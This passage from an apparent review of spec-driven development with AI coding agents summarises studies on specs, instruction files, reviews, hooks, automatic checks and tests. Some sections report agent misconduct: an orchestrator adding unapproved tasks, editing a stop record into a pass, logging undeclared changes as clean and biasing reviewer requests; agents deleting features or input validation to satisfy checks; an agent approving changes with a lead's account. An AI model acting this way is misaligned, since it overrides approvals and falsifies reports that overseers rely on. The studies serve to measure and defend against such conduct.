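Specs can easily contradict themselves. *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (Breunig, 2026) gives an example from whenwords, a small software library published as a text spec and a set of tests, with no code. A contributor noticed that the spec required rounding up in several situations where three of the tests required rounding down, so no agent could have satisfied both.

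Most of the 15 practitioners Claudino and colleagues interviewed agreed with each of the 40 practices, but some thought particular practices were unnecessary. One said of numerical limits that "now the AI figures this out", and another doubted that anyone would read the links between requirements and code that agents generate.

The researchers also compared projects with high and low scores for their specs. The table shows medians.

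| Measure | Lowest-scoring group | Highest-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Possible bugs per 1,000 lines, found by a scanner | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| Possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.092 |
| Contributors | 3 | 12.5 |

These results are weak evidence that better specs lead to better software. The difference in bugs per 1,000 lines could be due to chance, and the correlation between spec score and the share of bug-fixing commits is only −0.21. The projects with better specs also had about four times as many contributors, who may have improved both the specs and the code. The 40 practices come from the documents that best met a standard for requirements, and the projects behind those documents did not necessarily have the fewest defects. Claudino and colleagues treat the associations as hypotheses to test.

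### When the spec and the code disagree

Fourteen of the 21 people whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had seen specs and code diverge. One cause is implementation drift, in which the agent departs from the spec while carrying it out. If a spec requires a login session to expire after 30 minutes and the agent sets it to 60, the code is wrong. The other is spec decay, in which someone later changes the limit in the code to 60 on purpose but leaves the spec at 30, so the spec is wrong. Either way, the spec has 30 and the code has 60, so comparing them doesn't show which one to correct.

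The two problems also call for different responses. Reddit users who had seen implementation drift blamed their instructions or the model, and wrote more of their unstated conventions into instruction files. Interviewees who had seen spec decay put less in their specs or linked related specs together. Instruction files can also go out of date, so adding to them to reduce implementation drift can lead to more decay.

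Agents tend to trust outdated instruction files over the code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. In one project, the file required status messages to be printed, while the code wrote them to a log. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file contained an extra instruction to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report every inconsistency.

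| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the outdated instruction file. Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict, and in one reply it said the existing code went against the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

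Claude Code followed the outdated file less often when the choice involved money, doing so in fewer than half of those choices. In an earlier study by Mohammadi and colleagues, which Xu and Wu cite, agents made the same mistake as in the refund example. They wrote decimal arithmetic because an outdated rule required it, although the existing code used whole cents.

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the text reaches the model. The harness delivers an instruction file as an instruction, but code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority so that text hidden in a file can't take control of the agent. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. For example, an agent might assume that the instruction file describes how the team wants the code to look in future, which is sometimes true. A sentence stating whether the instruction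 file or the code takes precedence when they conflict would probably work under either explanation.

By the same reasoning, a spec that the agent finds while exploring the project might have less influence than an instruction file, because the spec arrives as tool output. Xu and Wu tested only instruction files.

Their sentence is also right only if the written rule is what has gone out of date, as it was in all 40 projects. Suppose the rule about whole cents is correct and an earlier agent broke it by storing refunds as decimals. An agent that follows the existing code will store the next kind of payment as decimals too. The second half of the sentence, about telling the developer, is safer because the developer can then decide whether to correct the rule or the code.

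### What developers gain and what it costs

Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said specs made agents' work more reliable. They described debugging less and giving agents larger tasks with less supervision. But many had adopted specs while the models were also improving quickly, and they couldn't separate the two effects. One thought the improvement had "largely to do with models becoming so much better". Another preferred to prompt the agent directly.

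One team on Reddit compared coding with and without specs. Its runs with specs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and after months of use the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." This is a single post, and Agarwal and colleagues report no details of the team's tests. The team could also easily have missed a benefit that appears only when someone changes the code months later.

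Several participants reported that a spec prevented rework, which may reduce the costs. They may not have paid less overall, though, and one complained that planning used 80% of the tokens.

A much larger study, Hill's *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?* (2026), examined 88,052 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 119 open-source repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identified spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the description of the change. A pull request that links to a short bug report might therefore count as spec-driven, while one that implements a detailed spec without mentioning it might not. The study measures how developers document a change, which is only loosely related to whether an agent worked from a spec. It also can't easily separate the effect of documentation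 from the effect of having careful developers, who probably write both better descriptions and better code.

### A reference for the agent or a reason for the user to think

If specs do help, it may be because the agent has a text to refer to, or because the user gives better instructions after working out what they want. If the second reason is the main one, the user could throw the spec away once the feature is finished, and would gain little from a spec that an agent wrote and nobody read.

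In experiments, texts such as Qu and colleagues' statements of scope and Yan and colleagues' ProjectGuard helped without any effort by the user. A spec can supply missing facts in the same way, and can do so again in later sessions.

The argument that specifications help by making users think about what they want is based on practitioners' accounts. One found that writing a spec "clarifies the objective even to yourself". Another reads the agent's draft while asking "is that what I want?" Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this thinking may account for much of the advantage of specifications over unplanned prompting. If so, plan mode and a good interview by the agent should provide much of the same benefit with less to maintain.

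Their interview data don't suggest that reading specs closely is the main source of the benefit. Six of the seven interviewees who read specs in full said that agents had become more reliable, as did all seven who skimmed or read only parts, and three of the five who left most of the review to agents. These groups are tiny, though, and someone who skims the final document may have done the thinking earlier, in the conversation that produced it.

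Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the explanations. People would work on the same tasks in three conditions: they write a spec and give it to the agent, they write a spec but the agent never sees it, or they write no spec. The two effects would then be

benefit of the reference = success with the spec − success with the spec withheld

benefit of thinking = success with the spec withheld − success without a spec

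If agents hypothetically succeeded on 70%, 62% and 50% of tasks in the three conditions, having the reference would add 8 percentage points and thinking would add 12. The second condition would have to let people write better prompts, since that is how thinking would help, but stop them from pasting in the spec.

To match ordinary use, the proposed experiment would need a condition in which an agent drafts the spec and the user barely reads it, since many people work this way. It would also need a second task some weeks later, in a new session, because the spec's lasting value as a reference would appear only then. The researchers also want to repeat the experiment with different models, which would show whether the benefit shrinks as models improve.

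### The case against long specs

Specs take longer to read as a project grows. A typical project in Agarwal and colleagues' sample has 19 specs of 673 words each, excluding OpenSpec's records of past changes. That is nearly 13,000 words, or close to an hour of reading at 240 words a minute. Participants said that in an existing system the spec can become larger than the code. According to Agentic Software Engineering's *Spec-Driven Development*, some tools generate long files that are hard to review, while others produce very unclear requirements.

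Like interviews and plans, the specification process can take more work than it saves on a small change. One Reddit user warned that anyone who uses a spec framework for small changes is "going to have a bad time" because of the overhead and the amount of documentation. More rules also give an agent more chances to break one, though Dente and colleagues' results don't show that adding rules makes an agent less likely to follow each one.

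Old specs can mislead agents too. In the sampled OpenSpec projects, archived changes outnumber lasting specs by about three to one, and the archived changes stay in the project folder, where an agent can find them. Three of the interviewees avoid this problem by discarding specs once the code is finished and recording the design elsewhere, for instance in acceptance tests. The discarded specs can no longer contradict the code, but they also can't serve as a reference.

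A team can also shorten the spec and keep it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that the lasting part contain only required behaviour, and that any implementation detail be labelled as specific to the current change. For refunds, the lasting part might be the clause about the refund page, the rule about balances and a few cases such as partial refunds. Table and function names could go in the plan, which the team can discard afterwards.

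A person should probably write or approve the acceptance criteria, even if an agent writes everything else. In Agarwal and colleagues' interviews, 11 of the 21 participants set or checked the criteria themselves, or defined or reviewed the tests. Only two of those 11 described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. This doesn't show that their software had fewer defects, and people who find verification easy may be more willing to do it. But a few criteria take much less time to read than a full spec. And if the agent writes the criteria, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in all three.

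## Checking the work against the specification

A spec, like a plan or an instruction file, doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. An agent can read requirement R-3, which limits the refund page to the signed-in customer's refunds, and still write a query that returns every customer's, so someone has to compare the finished work with the spec.

A developer can tell the agent to check its own work against the specification, have a person or a fresh session check it, or set up automatic checks that run whatever the agent decides. Hartman argues in *Introducing Consort* (2026) that controls on an agent differ mainly in what the agent can ignore, and calls reliance on instructions "enforcement by persuasion". Instructions often work, as Qu and colleagues' statements of scope did, but the agent can still break them. A separate reviewer doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation but can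 overlook a fault. An automatic check applies the same test every time, but somebody first has to turn the requirement into a program, which isn't always possible.

### Thirty-one audits of one change

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, describes a large change, made without human code review, to a coding agent with 717,725 lines of TypeScript in 3,648 files. Much of the program relied on the panel showing an AI session staying open until the AI had finished, and closing the panel stopped the work. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel while the work continued, then reopen the panel later with nothing missing or repeated. No test covered this behaviour, because the program had never had it.

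The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI has since released newer models), first wrote a spec that listed changes to 110 files. It then checked the spec against the existing code in 14 audits, each in a new session, making about 85 corrections and raising the number of files to 160. The first draft had missed nearly a third of the files on the final list, and the old assumption could have remained in any of them.

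Abenhaïm then froze the spec. The agent at first refused to start, because a partial implementation would have broken the spec's requirement that the change be all or nothing. It agreed to work in three parts and finished them in under two and a half hours. In another 17 audits, new sessions compared the code with the frozen spec and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped after two audits in a row found nothing.

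Nobody had run the program until then. It behaved as specified on first use, and the old unit tests still passed. Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

The number of corrections didn't fall steadily. The fifth audit of the code made two, the eighth made 13 and the fifteenth made ten, so one audit with few corrections is weak evidence that the work is finished. Two such audits may not be enough either. Only the last two audits examined the changes made in the fifteenth, and if each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a given fault, both would miss it 25% of the time.

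This is one task, done by one person using a tool distributed by their own company. There was no comparison, so five audits might have worked as well as 31. Abenhaïm had to estimate 25 of the 85 spec corrections because records were lost, and the agent decided what counted as a defect, so the total of 201 corrections isn't a count of confirmed bugs. Thirty sessions of use could miss faults that depend on rare timing, which were a main risk of this change. The agent's standing instructions are about 250,000 characters long, so the same routine might give different results with an ordinary setup.

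### What a fresh session adds

Abenhaïm's auditor was the same model that had written the code, but in a new session. The usual argument for a new session is that the original one still contains the reasoning behind the code's mistakes, which makes the model more likely to accept them. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this idea with Claude Opus 4.6, which now has successors. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work, ten of which were code, and compared four kinds of review. The table gives F1 scores, as in Sapunov's test, where 1 is perfect.

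| Reviewer | All work | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| New session, given only the finished work | 0.286 | 0.407 |
| Same session, one review | 0.271 | 0.370 |
| New session, also given the original request | 0.238 | 0.341 |
| Same session, second review | 0.217 | 0.319 |

A review in a new session did clearly better than a second review in the same session. Its small lead over a single review in the same session could be due to chance. Song originally reported a larger lead but later excluded one set of reviews whose records could not be verified.

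Even the better reviewers found only 27–28% of the errors. Repeating the review might find more. Ten reviews would find 96% of the errors if each independently found 27% (1 − 0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.96), but a model probably tends to miss the same errors each time, so the real figure would be lower. More reviews can also produce more false alarms. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), false alarms rose by 62% in the second round of another of Song's experiments.

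A review against a spec may do better, because the reviewer has something specific to look for. Most of Song's planted errors, such as wrong facts and internal contradictions, weren't departures from a written requirement. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three small services and compared the builder's own tests with tests written by a new session that had the spec. The new session's tests caught significantly more faults and also exposed ambiguities in the spec, though a few of the tests expected the wrong result. Using another company's model for the review didn't improve the results further.

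Having another model review the work sometimes helps. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs from 71.6% to 89.7%, while GPT-5.5's review of its own work raised it to 84.5%. No reviewer improved Opus 4.7's programs. Some reviews did harm, typically by replacing a working program with one that failed. The problems came from a benchmark, the reviewers couldn't run anything, and both models now have successors, so the results may not carry over to current agents on large projects.

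To limit such damage, Sion and April propose letting the reviewer report faults but not fix them. Their reviewer would send the builder only the steps that reproduce the fault. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a reviewer that accepts the work, returns it for repair, or refers the question to a person if the spec is ambiguous. For refunds, such a reviewer should send a page back for repair if it shows other customers' refunds, but ask the developer if the spec doesn't cover partial refunds.

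People can also review the work, but their time is limited. Abenhaïm cites telemetry from thousands of developers in which review times rose by up to 91% as AI helped produce more changes. A rule that requires human approval doesn't guarantee that a person reads the change. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a fintech startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. Of 263 changes merged under that rule, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account.

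### An agent in charge of its own checks

Abdo and Brom's own workflow relies almost entirely on instructions. The user approves the spec, the plan and the task list in turn. An orchestrator agent then gives each task to a separate agent, along with a list of the files that agent may change. After each group of tasks, the orchestrator compares the names, sizes and modification times of the project's files with those it recorded at the start. It must stop if it finds a change that no task declared.

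The researchers studied nine features from seven of their own projects. Nearly all the work ran on Claude Opus 5, which now has a successor. Five of the nine features were books, a research dossier or a research paper. The orchestrator reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, and the check stopped the work in only four.

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks | Stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
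| A program that syncs files to the cloud | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, with the researchers' request or permission | 3 | 0 |
| A command that verified a task | 1 | 0 |
| A task agent that ran an extra syntax check | 1 | 1 |

The four stops make the workflow look worse than it was, because most of the flagged changes were harmless and, in three more cases, the work paused for other reasons. How the orchestrator handled its own violations is more worrying.

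While revising a book, the orchestrator asked the researchers whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them. It took an unclear reply as permission to replace them and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved these tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited the tasks and started them without asking anyone. The researchers later ordered it to restore the figures, and the next check flagged this as an undeclared change. The orchestrator recorded a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop remained on record, but four minutes later the orchestrator was already checking the next group of tasks.

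The 11 flagged checks are also a minimum, because when Abdo and Brom read all the records, they found undeclared changes that the orchestrator had logged as clean. At least three times, it had made a new starting list that already included changes from outside the tasks. It also compromised the reviewer's independence by adding its own text to 39 of 81 recorded review requests, such as claims that it had already fixed earlier problems.

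A short program could have compared the two lists of files, since the comparison takes no judgement. Instead, the model that directed the work ran the comparison, interpreted the result and decided whether to continue. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge actions more favourably when they have just produced them, which may explain some of the leniency. An instruction to stop also conflicts with the instruction to finish the task. In a study by Dhruv and colleagues that Abdo and Brom cite, one agent loop ran 67 times although its prompt set a limit of 30.

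Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the comparison and enforce the stop, but they haven't tested this. They also had no comparison group, so they can't tell whether their controls prevented anything. The agents that carried out the tasks mostly kept to their listed files, but might have done so without a list. The researchers designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code did much of the analysis.

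### Checks the agent cannot skip

Many harnesses can run a check without relying on the model. Claude Code does this with hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points, such as before an edit or when the agent tries to finish. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook can block the edit or send the agent back to work with a reason. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes similar features in OpenHands, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

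Hooks can also fail. As in plan mode, a rule that covers only the editing tools misses changes made through shell commands. If a hook's script crashes, Claude Code usually lets the action proceed. A project's settings file can also switch off hooks, except those in centrally managed settings. Developers should therefore try to trigger a new hook on purpose before relying on it.

Writing a check for every rule takes work. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automates this by having models turn an instruction file into checks. The system splits the file into separate rules, keeps the headings that show where each rule applies, and sorts the rules into four kinds:

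- **Commands:** for example, a ban on one way of compiling the program. ContextCov intercepts the command before it runs.
- **Code patterns:** for example, a required style for short functions. It searches the structure of the code.
- **Program structure:** for example, a ban on the user interface importing from the database layer. It maps which files depend on which.
- **Design principles:** for example, a ban on using another component's stored settings. A model judges the change and can only give a warning.

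Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects, using GPT-5.2, which now has successors. A model wrote the instruction files from each project's existing documentation and settings, and ContextCov turned them into 788 checks, only 93 of which concerned design principles. Agents could revise their work up to five times in response to feedback.

| Feedback to the agent | Changes with no violations | Tasks solved |
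|---|---|---|
| None, only the instruction file | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Comments from Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The method partly explains the rise in compliance, because Sharma measured it using the same checks that had given one group of agents feedback, and the other two groups never saw those checks. The share of solved tasks is a fairer measure, and it at least suggests that enforcing the rules didn't hinder the work.

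Some of the checks were also wrong. People reviewed 384 violations that ContextCov had reported in the projects' existing code and judged 82.8% to be real, so about one report in six was a false alarm. ContextCov is designed to interpret unclear rules strictly. If the file requires one package manager, it blocks the alternatives everywhere, even if the author meant only one folder. Developers can read and edit the generated checks before using them, which seems worthwhile at that error rate.

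Hartman's framework, Consort, also enforces the order of the work. An ordinary program, not a model, moves the project from one stage to the next. A person must approve the spec and the list of tests, and Consort then locks both. It flags any attempt to delete or weaken a test, and it records success only when the tests have passed, whatever the agent reports. The tests run against a temporary copy of the real database, so the agent can't substitute a simplified imitation.

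Under these rules, Abdo and Brom's orchestrator couldn't have changed a stop into a pass. But Hartman gives no results yet. The paper describes an experiment to test the hypothesis that Consort leads to fewer regressions and more maintainable code. Consort requires a particular kind of database, and Hartman thinks the extra machinery isn't worthwhile for a throwaway prototype.

### Repairing the violation or deleting the feature

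When an automatic check finds a violation, the agent still has to fix it. Deleting the refund page would satisfy R-3, because the page could no longer show anyone else's refunds. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, measured how often agents delete a feature instead of fixing it.

Wynter prepared 25 small changes to ten open-source projects. Each added a feature that broke at least one of the project's rules, for example by printing to the console from the wrong part of the program or adding a command without its required test. Claude Code then tried to fix each change five times with each of three models. It either reviewed the change by itself or received a report from a commercial checker, CodeAssure, that gave the location of each violation and what the repair should achieve. CodeAssure also flagged any deletion of a file that the change had added, and Wynter repeated the experiment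 with this deletion check switched off.

A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the feature. In a removal, the violation was gone, but the agent had also deleted a new file or its contents, or undone a requested renaming.

| Model | Repaired, agent alone | Repaired, with checker | Removed, agent alone | Removed, no deletion check | Removed, with deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
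| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 25% | 23% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 35% | 14% | 0% |

Fable 5.1, the largest model (Anthropic has since released a newer Fable), removed the feature most often when it worked alone. A score based only on whether the violation was gone would have been 80%. Telling agents about the violations without objecting to deletions reduced feature removals for Fable 5.1, but hardly at all for Sonnet 5.5 and not for Haiku 4.5. Adding the deletion check nearly eliminated these removals.

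Agents still got around the deletion check, which looked only for missing or empty files. In 21 supposed repairs of Python code, the agent kept the new file but removed the part that checked users' input, which was the behaviour the change had added.

An incomplete report can also mislead an agent. One change broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of five attempts, Haiku fixed that call and left the other three broken. Without the checker, it repaired the problem every time. Haiku seems to have treated the report as complete, much as Liu and colleagues' agents skipped steps that were missing from a plan.

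Automatic checking may not have caused the whole improvement. Wynter had configured the checker with each project's rules, while agents working alone often had to discover them. When the problem was visible in the code, these agents repaired it in 44 of 45 runs without help. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same rules in an instruction file. Without the rules, reviews by GitHub Copilot in its standard setup didn't significantly improve the repairs, and nine free code-analysis tools together detected only 8 of the 31 planted violations. Wynter also works for the company that makes CodeAssure.

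The study also included five changes with nothing wrong. Without the checker, agents asked to review these changes edited code in most runs, and Sonnet did so every time. With the checker, which reported no problems, they left the code alone. The two groups had different instructions, which may explain the difference, but the result is still a reason to ask an agent for specific repairs instead of a general clean-up.

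### What a program can check in the refund feature

A program can check parts of most of the billing program's rules.

| Rule | A program can check | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds are in whole cents | The database column accepts only whole numbers | Whether 1999 means $19.99, and how to store yen |
| Customers see only their own refunds | Only one shared function reads the refunds table, and it requires a customer | Which staff reports may cover all customers |
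| The agent changes only the agreed files | The changed files match the list | Whether an extra change was necessary |
| Customers can see past refunds | The page exists and opens | Whether it shows what customers need |

It is easier to make all code that needs refunds use one function, and block any other access to the table, than to write a program that recognises every unsafe query. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a workflow with 188 machine-checkable rules, one of which similarly bans the core code from reading the computer's clock directly, so that the time always comes from a source that tests can control.

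The shared function can still receive the wrong customer. If the page takes the customer number from its web address, a customer who changes the number will see someone else's refunds, even though the code passes the check. A person or a fresh session could spot this by asking where the number comes from. Under Sion and April's sample requirements for a document service, one user must not be able to get another's documents by opening them directly, listing them, searching or exporting. For refunds, the reviewer should likewise try the accounts department's export as well as the page.

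All these checks assume that the spec is right. *claimcheck* (2026) illustrates the problem with a sorting program whose spec requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because the spec doesn't require the output to contain the original items. claimcheck uses two models to look for such gaps. One describes in plain English what the formal spec guarantees, without seeing the original request, and the other compares that description with the request. This could reveal that a spec had left out something the developer asked for, but not that it lacked a one-customer rule, because the request for refunds left that rule out too.

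## Tests written first, tests written by the agent and tests it cannot see

Developers can turn many acceptance criteria into tests, short programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. In test-driven development, the test comes before the code, in a repeated cycle:

1. Write a test for one piece of behaviour that the program doesn't have yet.
2. Run the test and watch it fail. If it passes already, it isn't testing anything new.
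3. Write enough code to make it pass.
4. Run the older tests too, tidy the code and start again.

A new test protects only the new behaviour, so the program's earlier behaviour is safe only if existing tests cover it and the agent runs them.

Writing the test first wouldn't by itself have prevented the error in the refund feature. The agent's own test, which issues a refund of 19.99 and checks for 19.99, would fail before the refund function existed and pass once the agent wrote one that stored decimals. The agent would have followed the test-first cycle exactly and still put the wrong assumption into both the test and the code.

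A better test would use something the agent didn't invent, such as the program's old balance calculation. A test that checks that a fully refunded customer owes $0.00 fails with decimal refunds, whether the agent writes it before or after the code.

### Telling an agent to test first

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, compared telling an agent how to do test-driven development with telling it which existing tests its change might break. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model, attempted the first 100 issues in SWE-bench Verified under three sets of instructions: the ordinary prompt, that prompt plus a test-first routine, and that prompt plus both the routine and a map of the project's tests.

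To make the map, a program reads the project and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests exercise which code. It then scores how likely each test is to be affected by a change:

score = 0.7 × weight for the kind of connection + 0.3 × confidence in the link

A test that directly exercises the changed code scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.965, while one that only imports the changed file scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.485. The agent receives the results as a text file, looks up the files it has changed, runs the tests listed for them and fixes any failures.

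| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Test-first routine | Routine and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Issues with a submitted change | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Older tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Changes that broke at least one older test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Changes that broke every older test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to know what to check more than they need a procedure. They suggest that the long routine left less room for code in a 32,000-token context window and led the agent to attempt larger changes.

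However, the map didn't reduce the share of changes that broke something. The difference in broken tests comes from very damaging changes on a few issues. The paper lists five, and without them the three rates would be about 1.8%, 1.6% and 1.7%. With the map, the agent submitted nothing for four of those five. Submitting nothing is better than submitting a change that breaks every test, but five issues are too few to show that the test-first routine causes such damage or that the map prevents it.

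The model was also a compressed version running on consumer hardware, and Alonso and colleagues say the strongest models may not react to the routine the same way. Their follow-up tested another small model on 25 issues. The model solved eight with the map and six without, and broke no older tests either way, so the follow-up couldn't confirm the main finding.

Pointing an agent to the relevant tests still seems worthwhile because it takes little effort. In Zou and colleagues' example, the agent narrowed a harmful fix only after it reran the tests for the files it had changed.

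### Workflows that run the tests and send failures back

*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found much larger benefits on a different kind of task, in which agents built 20 web applications from short descriptions. A testing model then opened each application in a browser, clicked through the tests and reported what went wrong.

The researchers tried three workflows. In the first, the agent built one feature at a time, and the harness tested each new feature together with all the earlier ones. In the second, the agent built everything, then went through up to five rounds of testing and repair. In the third, the agent had the testing tools and decided when to use them. The baseline agent received the same tests as text, but had no testing tools and only one attempt.

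The table shows the average score on the final tests, where a partial pass counts as half. "Minimal" is a bare harness that the researchers wrote.

| Coding model and harness | Baseline | One feature at a time | Whole project | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax M3, minimal | 65.1% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| MiniMax M3, OpenCode | 72.0% | 89.2% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
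| Qwen3.5, minimal, tested by Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5, minimal, tested by Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

Testing its own work did not reliably improve Qwen3.5's scores. It reported a failure in 56.2% of test runs, compared with 21.3% when Sonnet did the testing, partly because it reported its own clicking mistakes as faults in the application. The coding agent then tried to fix features that already worked. With Sonnet as the tester, Qwen3.5's scores rose under all three workflows, but only the gain in the last column is statistically significant.

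The baseline agent also had the tests from the start, so these gains come from running the tests and repairing the failures, and are little evidence about whether tests should be written before the code. The final score also used the same human-written tests that the agents had used during development. Sonnet 4.6 judged the final applications, which may favour those it had already tested during development. The study shows that an agent can get much closer to passing a set of tests if something reliable runs them and reports the failures, but it doesn't show how the applications would do on anything the tests left out.

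When Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests from the descriptions of 101 applications, the tests covered 88.9% of the 647 criteria that people had written. Many of the criteria they missed concerned details that the descriptions didn't state, such as a confirmation message or a notification. So a model that writes tests from a vague request tends to miss the same details as a model that writes code from it.

Repair also caused regressions. In the whole-project workflow, MiniMax M3's score on its own tests fell between rounds in 14 of the 20 applications, often after the agent edited shared code such as navigation. Liang and colleagues recommend keeping the best version instead of the last one.

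Three professional developers tried the system, each building one application with it and one without. Without it, they spent 4.7 minutes of an average 15.2-minute session testing the application and writing corrections. With it, sessions took 18.7 minutes, with a reported zero minutes of manual work after the start. That figure doesn't appear to include revising the proposed tests, which the developers had to do first. One developer said the system "removes the most frustrating part of the loop", meaning opening the browser, working out what was wrong and explaining it to the agent. With only three people and small applications, the trial shows that the system can work but gives only a rough idea of how much manual work it saves.

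### Turning the agent's design into checks

*CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents write checks before the code so that they stick to their own design. For each requirement, the agent traces a chain of functions from the point where a user triggers the feature to the visible result. It turns this chain into two kinds of check. Structural checks confirm that the functions exist, call each other and pass on the right data. Behavioural checks run parts of the chain, including with unusual inputs, and verify the results. The agent edits the code until both kinds pass or it runs out of turns.

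On 200 feature requests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed an average of 49.9% of the required tests with CodeSpec, 46.1% with a system that plans in prose and 41.1% with Claude Code. It finished only slightly different numbers of features, at 28, 26 and 23 respectively. On a 100-task version of the benchmark, the very simple Mini-SWE-Agent finished 24 features, more than CodeSpec's 17. CodeSpec therefore seems to help agents make progress on a feature more than it helps them finish it.

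Wang and colleagues also gave the agent the same design as ordinary text. On short instructions, the agent did about equally well with the text and with the checks. On instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, it passed 71.8% of the tests with the checks and 43.8% with the text. In runs of more than 200 turns, it passed 65.2% with the checks and 51.2% with the text. The comparison divides only 30 tasks into groups, so the exact differences are unreliable. The pattern is still what one would expect if agents lose track of a written plan during long work, since a failing check shows the model the part it missed.

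The structural checks can make an agent follow its design, but the agent wrote that design. If it never noticed that refunds must go through a function that limits results to one customer, no structural check will test whether the code uses that function.

### Whether the agent's own tests help

Many agents write tests without being told to. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how this relates to success on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, using six models that all now have successors. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the issues and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

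Such comparisons between models can't show what the tests contribute, so Chen and colleagues changed the instructions and ran four of the models again.

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
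| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in solved issues is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 issues it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. The results still don't rule out a modest benefit from tests, since Kimi's true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

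The effect may be small partly because many of these files hardly test anything. In the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 lines that print a value and five that check one. A printed value helps the agent understand the program, but the file won't fail if that value later becomes wrong. Agents in every group could still run the project's existing tests or try out code directly, so the experiment measures the value of new test files, not of testing in general.

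It also stops when the issue is fixed. A test may be most useful months later, when another session changes the same code. The agents Cuadron and Gupta tested did slightly better on the next request when they could see the earlier tests, but those tests came from the projects' developers.

Agents' own tests are often wrong. *REAgent* (2026) found that only 13% of the tests models wrote without special guidance were correct, meaning that they reproduced the bug, passed with the developers' fix and raised no false alarm about older behaviour. With a more elaborate method, an average of 23% to 46% were correct, and the share rose with the number of iterations. The paper reports that even imperfect tests improved the final code. But a faulty test can also mislead agents, and those in Liu and colleagues' work spent the rest of a run trying to satisfy one.

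### Tests that follow the code

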